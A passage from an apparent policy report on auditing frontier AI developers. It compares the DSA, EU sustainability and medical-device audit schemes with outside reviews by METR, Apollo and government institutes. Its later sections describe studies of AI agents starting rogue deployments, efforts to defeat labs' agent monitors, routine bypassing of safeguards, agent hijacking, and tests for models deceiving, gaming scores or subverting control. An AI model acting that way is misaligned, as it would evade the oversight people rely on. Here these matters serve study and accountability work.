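Suppose that in 2030 a registered auditor that is also an IVO reports that M's developer follows its framework, including a promise to run the filter wherever M is available. The audit plan called for trial requests on four cloud services, but the team ran short of time, tried only three, and left the space for the fourth result blank in the audit file. The fourth service had no filter, someone used M there to help make a pathogen, and 300 people died.

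Before the disaster, probably only the audit team would have known about the blank. A colleague could have reported it, with some protection from AB 1405. The developer would normally see the report but not the audit file, and neither Californian law provides for routine inspections. In finance, PCAOB inspectors might have found the blank, but only if they had chosen that audit and that part of it.

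Afterwards, the agency could investigate and the victims' lawyers could demand the file in court, if it still existed. SB 813 makes poor documentation a reason to remove an IVO but does not say how long an IVO must keep its audit files. The agency should set a minimum period in its criteria, because a firm that can lawfully delete a file after a year may never have to explain a gap in it.

The victims would first sue the developer, which had promised to keep the filter on but had it switched off. If the developer cited the clean audit in its defence, the victims could point to the blank space. Under the early draft of SB 813, if the auditor had certified M, the developer would have started with the presumption in its favour, so the victims would have needed the file even more.

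Suing the auditor would be harder. *Bily* concerned financial losses, and courts tend to be more generous to people with physical injuries. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in her new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. But she had relied on the seal in buying the shoes, whereas people killed by a pathogen may never have heard of M. Their families would have to argue that the auditor took on a job meant to protect the public and did it carelessly. That argument might succeed, but no court has yet ruled on an audit like this.

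They would also have to show that the missing test mattered. They could in this case, because a single trial request would probably have revealed that the filter was off. If the team had instead skipped an interview or a second biology test, nobody could say with confidence what the skipped step would have shown.

The developer could sue the auditor too, though its own failure to run the filter would weaken the claim and the contract might cap the damages. Its shareholders could also sue, but they would normally have to prove fraud or recklessness. Their case would be easier if the developer had just sold shares and had used the audit report in the offering documents with the auditor's consent. A suit against the agency would probably fail, because California generally protects public bodies from liability for discretionary licensing decisions.

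Plaintiffs who win a lawsuit against an auditor might still collect little. At $5 million per death, damages for 300 deaths would be $1.5 billion, while a small nonprofit evaluator might have a few million dollars and some insurance. An auditor that can't pay the full damages from a disaster also has less financial reason to prevent it.

For catastrophic risks, inspection looks more promising than lawsuits because it can find a missing test while there is still time to run it. Inspection would also be simpler than in finance in one respect, because there are only about six leading developers and an inspector could read every audit file each year instead of a sample. But the inspector would need staff who understand the tests, and would have to hire them from the same few hundred people who might otherwise do the audits.

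## Audits of other regulated disclosures: online platforms, sustainability reports and medical devices

Since 2024, auditors have examined the risk assessments that TikTok, Amazon, X and other large online platforms write about themselves, as the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires. An AI auditor would have to do similar work. The EU also has outsiders check sustainability reports and medical devices, and both schemes have had problems that AI audits could share.

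### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population (about 45 million people) use every month. Article 34 requires these companies to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that come from the design or use of their services (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to human rights, elections, public security, public health and children. Companies must repeat the assessment every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks.

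Article 35 requires the company to reduce the risks with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. Article 37 requires it to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

An AI developer's risk assessment corresponds fairly well to Article 34, and its safeguards to Article 35. The articles also use words, such as "proportionate", that are about as vague as those in a safety framework.

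### The rules for platform auditors

Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436*, auditors aim for reasonable assurance, as in a full financial audit, and must consider the same inherent, control and detection risks.

Under the DSA, the company chooses its auditor and must check that the auditor is independent and competent. The auditor may not sell the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. It also may not audit the company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. Several firms can share the work if no single firm knows enough about, for example, both algorithms and children's rights.

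Auditors have strong formal rights. The company must give them access to data, documents, premises, test environments and staff without undue delay, and it may not influence their methods. An error in the test environment counts as a misstatement, as does a false figure in a document. The audit report must annex the contract between the company and the auditor and disclose any changes they made to it during the audit.

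For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who cannot reach reasonable assurance about a duty must explain why. The company must publish the report within three months, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It must also publish a response that justifies any refusal to follow the auditor's recommendations.

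The rules on audit criteria are weaker. Auditors have to base their criteria on the benchmarks that the company uses to monitor its own compliance. If the company meets its benchmarks but the auditor thinks they are poor, the auditor should give a "positive with comments" conclusion. Under a rule like this, M's auditor might have to pass the developer even if the 70% cutoff made no sense, and put the objection in the comments. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to be able to define their own criteria.

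The regulation requires auditors to judge whether the company identified its risks appropriately and whether its measures are effective, partly by comparing the risks before and after the company introduced those measures. Auditors could therefore go well beyond the company's benchmarks, but few did at first.

### The first two rounds

In the first round, in 2024, auditors reported on 19 platforms and search engines, and Deloitte, EY and KPMG carried out 17 of the audits. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports for the DSA Observatory at the University of Amsterdam. Most auditors checked only procedure under Articles 34 and 35. They confirmed that the company had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a measure for reducing it, and they usually gave a positive conclusion.

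The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, for example, recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment before launch. They did not say that any particular feature should have had one. To do that, they would have had to decide how large an effect on risk counts as "critical", and there was no accepted answer. Albert's main criticism is that, without settled benchmarks, the platforms largely set the standards for judging their own work.

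Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports the results of the second round of audits, in late 2025, using figures from KPMG, which is a DSA auditor. Nineteen platforms received a negative overall opinion, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one. A platform can have dozens of duties, and failing one is enough for a negative overall opinion. Most conclusions on individual duties were positive (79%, up from 72% the year before), and the negative share fell from 11% to 6%.

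The improvement may be smaller than these figures suggest. The remaining 15% were positive with comments, so the three shares add up to 100% and seem to exclude duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If one auditor reaches a negative conclusion on a duty and the next auditor reaches none, the negative share falls even if the company has changed nothing. Something like this happened at X.

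### How X responded to a critical audit

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to give negative conclusions on assessing and reducing systemic risks. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the data-related risks but did not provide it.

FTI also objected to how X treated its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X counted the policy only as a way to reduce risk, while FTI expected X to consider that leaving the posts up could also create risk.

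X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission was already investigating the same matters and might interpret the law differently. It then hired a new auditor, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Of the 19 platforms and search engines in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

X was entitled to change auditors, which can be healthy, and nobody outside the company knows for certain why it did. But when a company can replace a critical auditor with one who predictably says less, other auditors will notice. The public at least knows what FTI thought, because X had to publish the report, whereas the companies in METR's pilot could have withdrawn quietly.

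### Why auditors declined to conclude

BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include Deloitte, EY, KPMG and BDO. In many cases, the group advises auditors not to give a conclusion on a duty that the Commission is investigating. In the first round of audits, auditors declined to give a conclusion on Articles 34 and 35 for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

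The group's stated reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert thinks auditors also worry about professional or legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. The stated reason would be a weak justification in a financial audit, because a pending lawsuit does not normally prevent an opinion, even though the other side may hold evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert also cites Daniel Holznagel's argument that the legal basis for these refusals is doubtful. As of December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed the question.

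As a result, auditors reached fewer conclusions about the companies that most worried the regulator. The same could easily happen in AI. If a government opened an investigation after an incident like the intrusion at Hugging Face, an auditor who followed this practice would give no conclusion on the developer's security, perhaps for years. Rules for AI audits should state that an investigation alone is not a reason to withhold a conclusion. They should also protect auditors who reach a careful conclusion that the regulator later rejects.

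### The 2026 round

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the third round on 1 December, when some companies had yet to publish. FTI had rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to introduce age verification across its site, and FTI rejected its argument that verification would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adult users' privacy.

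This shows that an auditor can judge a safeguard inadequate, not just badly documented, and that a company can receive the same bad result twice without changing its policy.

FTI had more guidance than most auditors did in 2024, because the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025. Under these guidelines, asking users their age is no longer enough. They are not binding, but most companies now compare their own measures with them, and they are the kind of outside benchmark that critics had said was missing. Pornhub's first bad rating probably covered a period mostly before the guidelines came out, so they cannot fully explain it.

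Other reports from this round show how a company can describe a risk in a way that suits it. X is under investigation over the risk of its chatbot, Grok, generating sexual images of people without their consent. Scott and Jahangir found that X's assessment acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to produce but mostly treated them as made elsewhere. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. An auditor could confirm every label without learning how many AI-generated videos TikTok missed.

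### Fines and the use of audits

By July 2026 the Commission had issued three fines under the DSA (Jahangir, 2026). It fined X €120 million in December 2025 over transparency, including its advertising records and verification badges. It fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million in May 2026 and AliExpress €550 million in July, and both of these fines directly concerned risk assessment.

The Commission found that Temu had not diligently identified, analysed and assessed the risks from illegal products on its site, according to RTP's *Comissão Europeia multa Temu em 200 milhões por riscos para a saúde* (2026). Cyprus Mail (2026) reported that AliExpress had failed to assess realistically whether it had enough staff to review potentially illegal products. The company called its fine disproportionate and said it invested heavily in assessing and reducing risks.

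An auditor could have checked the staffing. In an invented example, a marketplace that has to review 100,000 suspicious listings a day needs 200 people on duty if each can review 500. But KPMG, which audited AliExpress in the first round, was among the auditors that declined to reach a conclusion on Articles 34 and 35. The regulator therefore reached a verdict on duties on which KPMG had not reached a conclusion.

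The fines are hard to trace to an audit. Albert writes that the Commission's decisions rest on its own legal findings and that audits can only add to the factual background. However, Scott (2025) writes in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* that regulators used the first round of reports to identify the most common risks across the EU.

Enforcement may help auditors more than it has benefited from their work. In October 2026, the Commission accepted Temu's plan to carry out a risk analysis specific to its platform and use "reliable metrics" to measure whether its safeguards work (*EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, The Brussels Times, 2026). This should give Temu's next auditor something more definite to check.

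In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, the main product of the frontier developer OpenAI, to the DSA's list of very large search engines, as Peers notes. The first audit period begins four months after the company is notified, and the auditor must finish the report within a year of that date, so the first audit should be complete by about December 2027. It will cover risks such as illegal content and harm to children, but probably not OpenAI's unreleased models, because the DSA applies to services that people in the EU use.

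### Sustainability reports and the second step that never came

Large companies in the EU also have to report on their greenhouse gas emissions, their workers' conditions and other effects on people and the environment. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which the EU adopted in 2022, requires an outside check of these reports, but only to limited assurance.

The furniture maker's auditor can check its factory's emissions against gas and electricity bills. Emissions from cutting and transporting the timber are harder to check because they occur at dozens of other companies, some of which have never measured them. The furniture maker may have to estimate these emissions by multiplying the tonnes of timber it buys by an industry average. It also decides which topics are important enough to report, and the auditor checks how it made that decision. An AI developer makes a similar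 choice when it decides which threats to include in a risk assessment.

Many companies were collecting sustainability data for the first time and lacked the internal controls that financial auditors rely on. The audits also had no common standard, and companies worried about the cost. The EU therefore began with limited assurance and planned to move to reasonable assurance from 2028 if feasible.

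In February 2026 the EU adopted a revision, known as the Omnibus, that cancelled the move to reasonable assurance. It also limited mandatory reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover, which exempted most of the roughly 50,000 companies the original law would have covered. In the US, the SEC's 2024 climate rule would also have required limited assurance from the largest companies at first and reasonable assurance later. The SEC suspended the rule within weeks and stopped defending it in court in 2025.

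The EU cancelled the second step mainly because of cost, not because auditors had tried it and failed. The IAASB had published an international standard for sustainability audits in 2024 that covers both levels of assurance.

This is a bad sign for plans to start AI audits at AAL-1 and make them stricter later. Starting at a low level makes sense when few people know how to do more, but it gives the companies that will have to pay for stricter audits years to lobby against them. Half a dozen AI developers could lobby together more easily than 50,000 companies, but cost is a much weaker objection when the companies are so few and so rich.

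### Medical devices and the PIP scandal

A company that wants to sell a higher-risk medical device in the EU, such as a pacemaker or a breast implant, needs a certificate from a notified body. Notified bodies are organisations, mostly private, that national governments have authorised to check devices. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays it. If the notified body refuses a certificate, the manufacturer can't sell the device, so a notified body's findings have more force than a platform auditor's. But the manufacturer also has more reason to look for a lenient notified body.

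The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German notified body TÜV Rheinland in 1997. The design that TÜV Rheinland examined specified an approved medical silicone, but for years PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone that was not approved for use in people. TÜV Rheinland announced its regular visits in advance, and PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that staff had hidden the evidence from the inspectors.

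French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported that unusually many PIP implants were rupturing. By then, roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received the company's implants. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

The company's purchase records could have revealed that it was using unapproved silicone. For example, a manufacturer that sells 100,000 implants containing 300 grams of silicone each needs at least 30 tonnes of it. If its invoices show that it bought only 10 tonnes of the approved kind, most of the implants must contain something else.

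### What the courts said, and the reform

PIP went out of business, so many women sued TÜV Rheinland. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued in Germany that the certifier would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required.

In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary steps to find out. The court also said that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but that national law determines when patients can claim compensation.

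Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim because nothing had given TÜV Rheinland reason for suspicion. In a different case in 2020, the court accepted that patients can in principle sue a careless notified body. A Paris appeals court went further in 2021 and held TÜV Rheinland liable for negligence.

The Court of Justice's rule is similar to the one for financial auditors who receive forged documents, and it is fair to a certifier deceived by a client. However, it also gives certifiers a reason not to look hard, since one that does not check invoices will not find the evidence in them that would oblige it to investigate.

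The EU's *Medical Device Regulation* (2017), which has applied since 2021, largely closed this gap. Notified bodies must now audit manufacturers of higher-risk devices every year, visit without warning at least once every five years, and test samples. A lead auditor should normally stop auditing a manufacturer after three years. Before a government authorises a notified body, experts from the Commission and other member states help assess it.

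Manufacturers also may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment. They must tell a new body about any earlier application that they withdrew or that another body refused. AI developers could easily follow the same rule. A new auditor would then have reason to ask whether the previous one had been about to give a bad result.

Manufacturers still choose and pay the notified bodies that certify their devices. The stricter rules also reduced the number of notified bodies, which led to long queues, and in 2023 the EU had to postpone deadlines for many older devices to 2027 or 2028. AI developers could face similar delays if only two or three auditors met a demanding standard.

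The table below compares the three schemes with the audit of a listed US company's accounts.

| | US company accounts | Online platforms | EU sustainability reports | EU medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria | An outside accounting board | EU law in broad terms, with benchmarks from the platform | EU reporting standards, though the company decides which topics matter | EU law and technical standards |
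| Who pays | The company | The platform | The company | The manufacturer |
| Assurance level | Reasonable | Reasonable | Limited | A certificate, valid for up to five years |
| Who inspects the auditor | The PCAOB | Nobody routinely | National authorities | National authorities, with help from EU experts |
| What follows a bad report | The SEC normally rejects the accounts | The platform must respond publicly, and the Commission may investigate | Readers see the criticism, and national authorities may act | The manufacturer cannot sell the device |

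## Outside reviews of AI developers so far

EU law requires large online platforms and breast implant makers to undergo outside checks. Frontier AI developers have mostly invited their reviewers and decided what they would review and when. Several of these reviews still found problems.

Most outside work has been testing, which for model M would mean giving it the 200 laboratory questions again. Reviewing the developer's reasoning would mean asking whether M's score of 61% supports the claim that it is safe to release. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports on models since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer, which was always OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered Chinese models that METR could test without the developer's help because anyone can download them.

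At least six reviews of a developer's reasoning are public. METR, which accepts free use of models but no fees, took part in all six. Five concern Anthropic's risk reports, and one concerns how OpenAI tested a model before publishing its weights. The reviews assessed accuracy or adequacy, but none checked whether the company had complied with its safety framework.

### Research speed at Anthropic, November 2026

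Anthropic's automated-research threshold depends partly on whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure this from inside the company. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 1,100 hours, about a twentieth of the time McKesson & Robbins's auditors spent on the 1937 accounts.

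METR's team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic also shared forecasts for a future model, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

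METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on the main measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reported that other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. These ranges are too wide for anyone to be confident whether the speed-up was more or less than twofold. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

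On the same day, METR published its review of the August Risk Report's section on automated research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but questioned how Anthropic had described its speed-up from AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

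A financial auditor might well have accepted Anthropic's estimate, since a figure just below two is within any reasonable range. The presentation is harder to defend, because readers of the public version would not have guessed that Anthropic thought it might already have passed two. The wording also mattered for oversight, because Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model past the threshold and has serious redactions. Anthropic invited METR anyway. Mowshowitz noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could also have requested a review of the August report but had not.

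In the week METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It is unclear whether METR's work influenced the filing. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interpreted METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view and had no part in the assessment.

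The public cannot check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, especially when the finding is that AI development is already speeding up. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of company accounts do not see the auditor's working papers either, but PCAOB inspectors do, while no regulator routinely inspects METR's working papers.

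### Reviews from October 2025 to October 2026

Two weeks earlier, METR had reviewed the August report's section on misalignment under much weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it, but did neither. After hearing Anthropic's comments, the reviewers made some minor edits but changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers who see only the report can judge whether an argument is sound, but they are unlikely to discover that a filter was off when the company believed it was on.

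In a pilot published in May 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning that they would run without the company's knowledge or permission. METR built its own case rather than reviewing someone else's argument. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. METR tested internal models and could read their step-by-step reasoning. It considered what harm the agents could do, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. Each company also received a private report. None of the 12 partnership tests on METR's list involved Google or Meta, so the pilot gave the public a rare outside view of those two companies.

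Earlier that month, METR (2026) had published its most critical review, which covered the section on automated research in the February Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the possible answers were too coarse, and people tend to answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

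The miscount probably made little difference to the statistics. If 16 randomly chosen employees all say that a model could not do their job, the 95% upper bound on the share of all employees who would disagree is about 17%. With 15 employees, it is about 18%. Neither sample is large enough to rule out a substantial minority who thought the model was good enough. But the miscount was a factual error of the kind an audit should catch.

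METR's more important objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's original report alone. Financial auditors also use later events to check estimates. However, if Opus 4.6 had been dangerous, this evidence would have come too late to prevent its release.

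METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote a second review to cover the changes. In this second review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

In March, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report and other private material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would help in places. METR first reviewed the version of 11 February, then a revision received on 3 March, which it expected the public version to follow. The sequence suggests that METR's comments improved the report, though Anthropic may have planned some of the changes anyway.

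The first review of this kind was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, from October 2025. METR agreed with Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, was very low but not negligible. Anthropic shared drafts both with and without redactions so METR could judge whether the redactions would mislead readers.

### OpenAI's risk judgements

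Outsiders have published less about OpenAI's reasoning. The clearest case is from August 2025, just before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models with public weights. Because anyone could retrain the models after release, OpenAI first tried to make the larger one as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that even this version did not reach its High level.

METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed a draft of OpenAI's method and some unpublished details. OpenAI reported acting on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It ran new analyses and replaced an outdated virology test. OpenAI reached the same conclusion and went ahead with the release, but the reviewers had improved the evidence while it could still have affected the decision.

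METR's report on GPT-5, from the same week, was mainly a test of the model, but METR also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" about matters METR could not verify itself. METR's Lucas Sato later wrote that the published report left out details of the checklist, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected the conclusions. The checklist resembles the letter in which a company's managers confirm facts to their financial auditor. Auditors must obtain that letter but may not substitute it for other evidence.

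METR also lists exercises in which it tried to defeat the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal AI agents. It has published a brief investigation of how OpenAI's models behaved in the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Government testers

In late 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. They examined its abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development, and tried to get around its safeguards. About a month after the release, they published their results, reporting that they could routinely defeat the safeguards they tested. Releasing the model anyway may have been reasonable, because weak safeguards matter much less on a model that cannot do much harm.

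The two institutes later found faults that OpenAI could fix. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker who combined them with a trick for taking control of an AI agent could succeed about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways around its biological safeguards, and some of these reports also led to fixes.

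These institutes do not depend on developers' fees, and governments can give them secret information about weapons that a private evaluator would struggle to obtain. But their work was still testing, and a government team can discover that a filter fails without learning who approved the release or what those people knew.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently begun to put evaluators on site. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also working as evaluators, and Anthropic is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

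Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed this arrangement in September. He wrote that the evaluators could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, security-sensitive or legally privileged material, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

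On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of "employee level" access. The pilots that OpenAI announced in November seem much more restrictive than that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reached the same view but welcomed the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI had acted voluntarily.

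The most ambitious of the four pilots is Apollo Research's. Under the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert human control.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about doing so, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

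Apollo's review of OpenAI is close to an audit, because the claims under review are definite and Apollo will publish two reports on them. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for them just because it dislikes a finding. Apollo may explain how any redactions limit what readers can judge.

The rule on interviews is more troubling. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it cannot publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers cut a test short. If no record confirms this and OpenAI declines to attest to it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined, but not what the engineer said. A careful financial auditor would also look for other evidence before relying on one engineer's memory, but would not need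 the client's permission to report a problem. OpenAI's staff may also be cautious in interviews after the dismissals in October.

The other pilots have narrower aims. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and models gaming their scores. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run.

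Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements. It will publish some findings, but the work is closer to consulting than to an audit. More engagements should follow soon, because the six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

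### How developers respond to findings

An evaluation does little good if the developer ignores it. The best available numbers on whether developers act on evaluations come from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. Stephen Casper, who also led the 2024 paper on black-box access, and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports, dated March 2023 to August 2026, contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

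The researchers classed 211 of the findings as adverse, meaning they might point to a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk. For each of the 179, they looked for a public statement in which the company credited the outside finding and described a specific, proportionate fix, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model. They found none for 154 (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

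Developers probably respond more often than the 86% figure suggests. A company that fixed a fault quietly, or announced the fix without mentioning the evaluators, would count as not having responded. Some companies may not want to publicize a weakness that attackers could still exploit in older models. The study therefore cannot show that developers ignored 154 warnings, but the public cannot confirm that they acted on them. The EU's rules for online platforms partly avoid this problem by requiring companies to publish their responses to auditors' recommendations.

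The study compares how companies responded to findings, not how much access each gave to outsiders. METR's list gives only a rough idea of access, since it covers one evaluator and leaves out all of the government institutes' work. A developer that hardly appears on it may have worked with other evaluators.

### Timing and choice

These reviews are hard to dismiss as public relations, even though the developers invited the reviewers. METR publicly said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and Anthropic kept working with METR and later gave it more access. The reviewers of gpt-oss got OpenAI to change its tests.

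METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May and November but still accepted that the risk was low. This may be because the models were fairly safe, or because companies invite reviews of claims they expect to survive. Nobody can tell from the public record which explanation is right, because no outside body picked the claims at random. None of these reviews seems to have delayed a release.

Several reviews also came late. The August Risk Report described the situation on 15 July, and METR published its review of the automated-research section on 5 November, almost four months later. By then Anthropic had released another model, Claude Opus 5.5. Annual accounts are also a few months old when shareholders get them, but the furniture maker's warehouse has usually not changed much in the meantime. If METR is right about Anthropic's pace, Anthropic made about as much progress in those four months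 as it used to make in eight.

### Whether evaluators can keep up

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluator METR warn that models' capabilities relevant to AI R&D "are getting harder to measure". When a model can complete nearly every task in a test, the test cannot measure how much better the next model is, so someone has to invent harder tasks and work out how to grade them.

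In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing may be premature because companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Apollo's pilot does start from four definite claims, but its reviewers still have to decide what would count as evidence against them.

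Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo benefits if developers hire more evaluators, but its argument is sound because one of the models involved was unreleased.

Moving into the developer's offices could compromise evaluators' independence. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that evaluators who join the staff for Friday drinks will find it harder to criticise them. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Many of Arthur Andersen's auditors also had desks at Enron. But Chiodo insists that auditors need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Evaluators could visit often without moving in, or rotate their teams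 every few months, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

Rotation also requires more people. METR used the equivalent of two and a half staff for 11 weeks to study one question at one company. Studying four questions at each of six developers in the same way would take about 60 people for each 11-week round. A field with a few hundred specialists could supply them, but fewer would then be free to develop the harder tests that the next models will require.

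## What the laws and pledges of 2026 require

Nearly every outside review of a frontier developer so far has been voluntary, and US law still allows developers to refuse. Starting in January 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. Six companies have promised the White House that they will each hire an auditor by the end of 2026.

### Disclosure without an audit in California and New York

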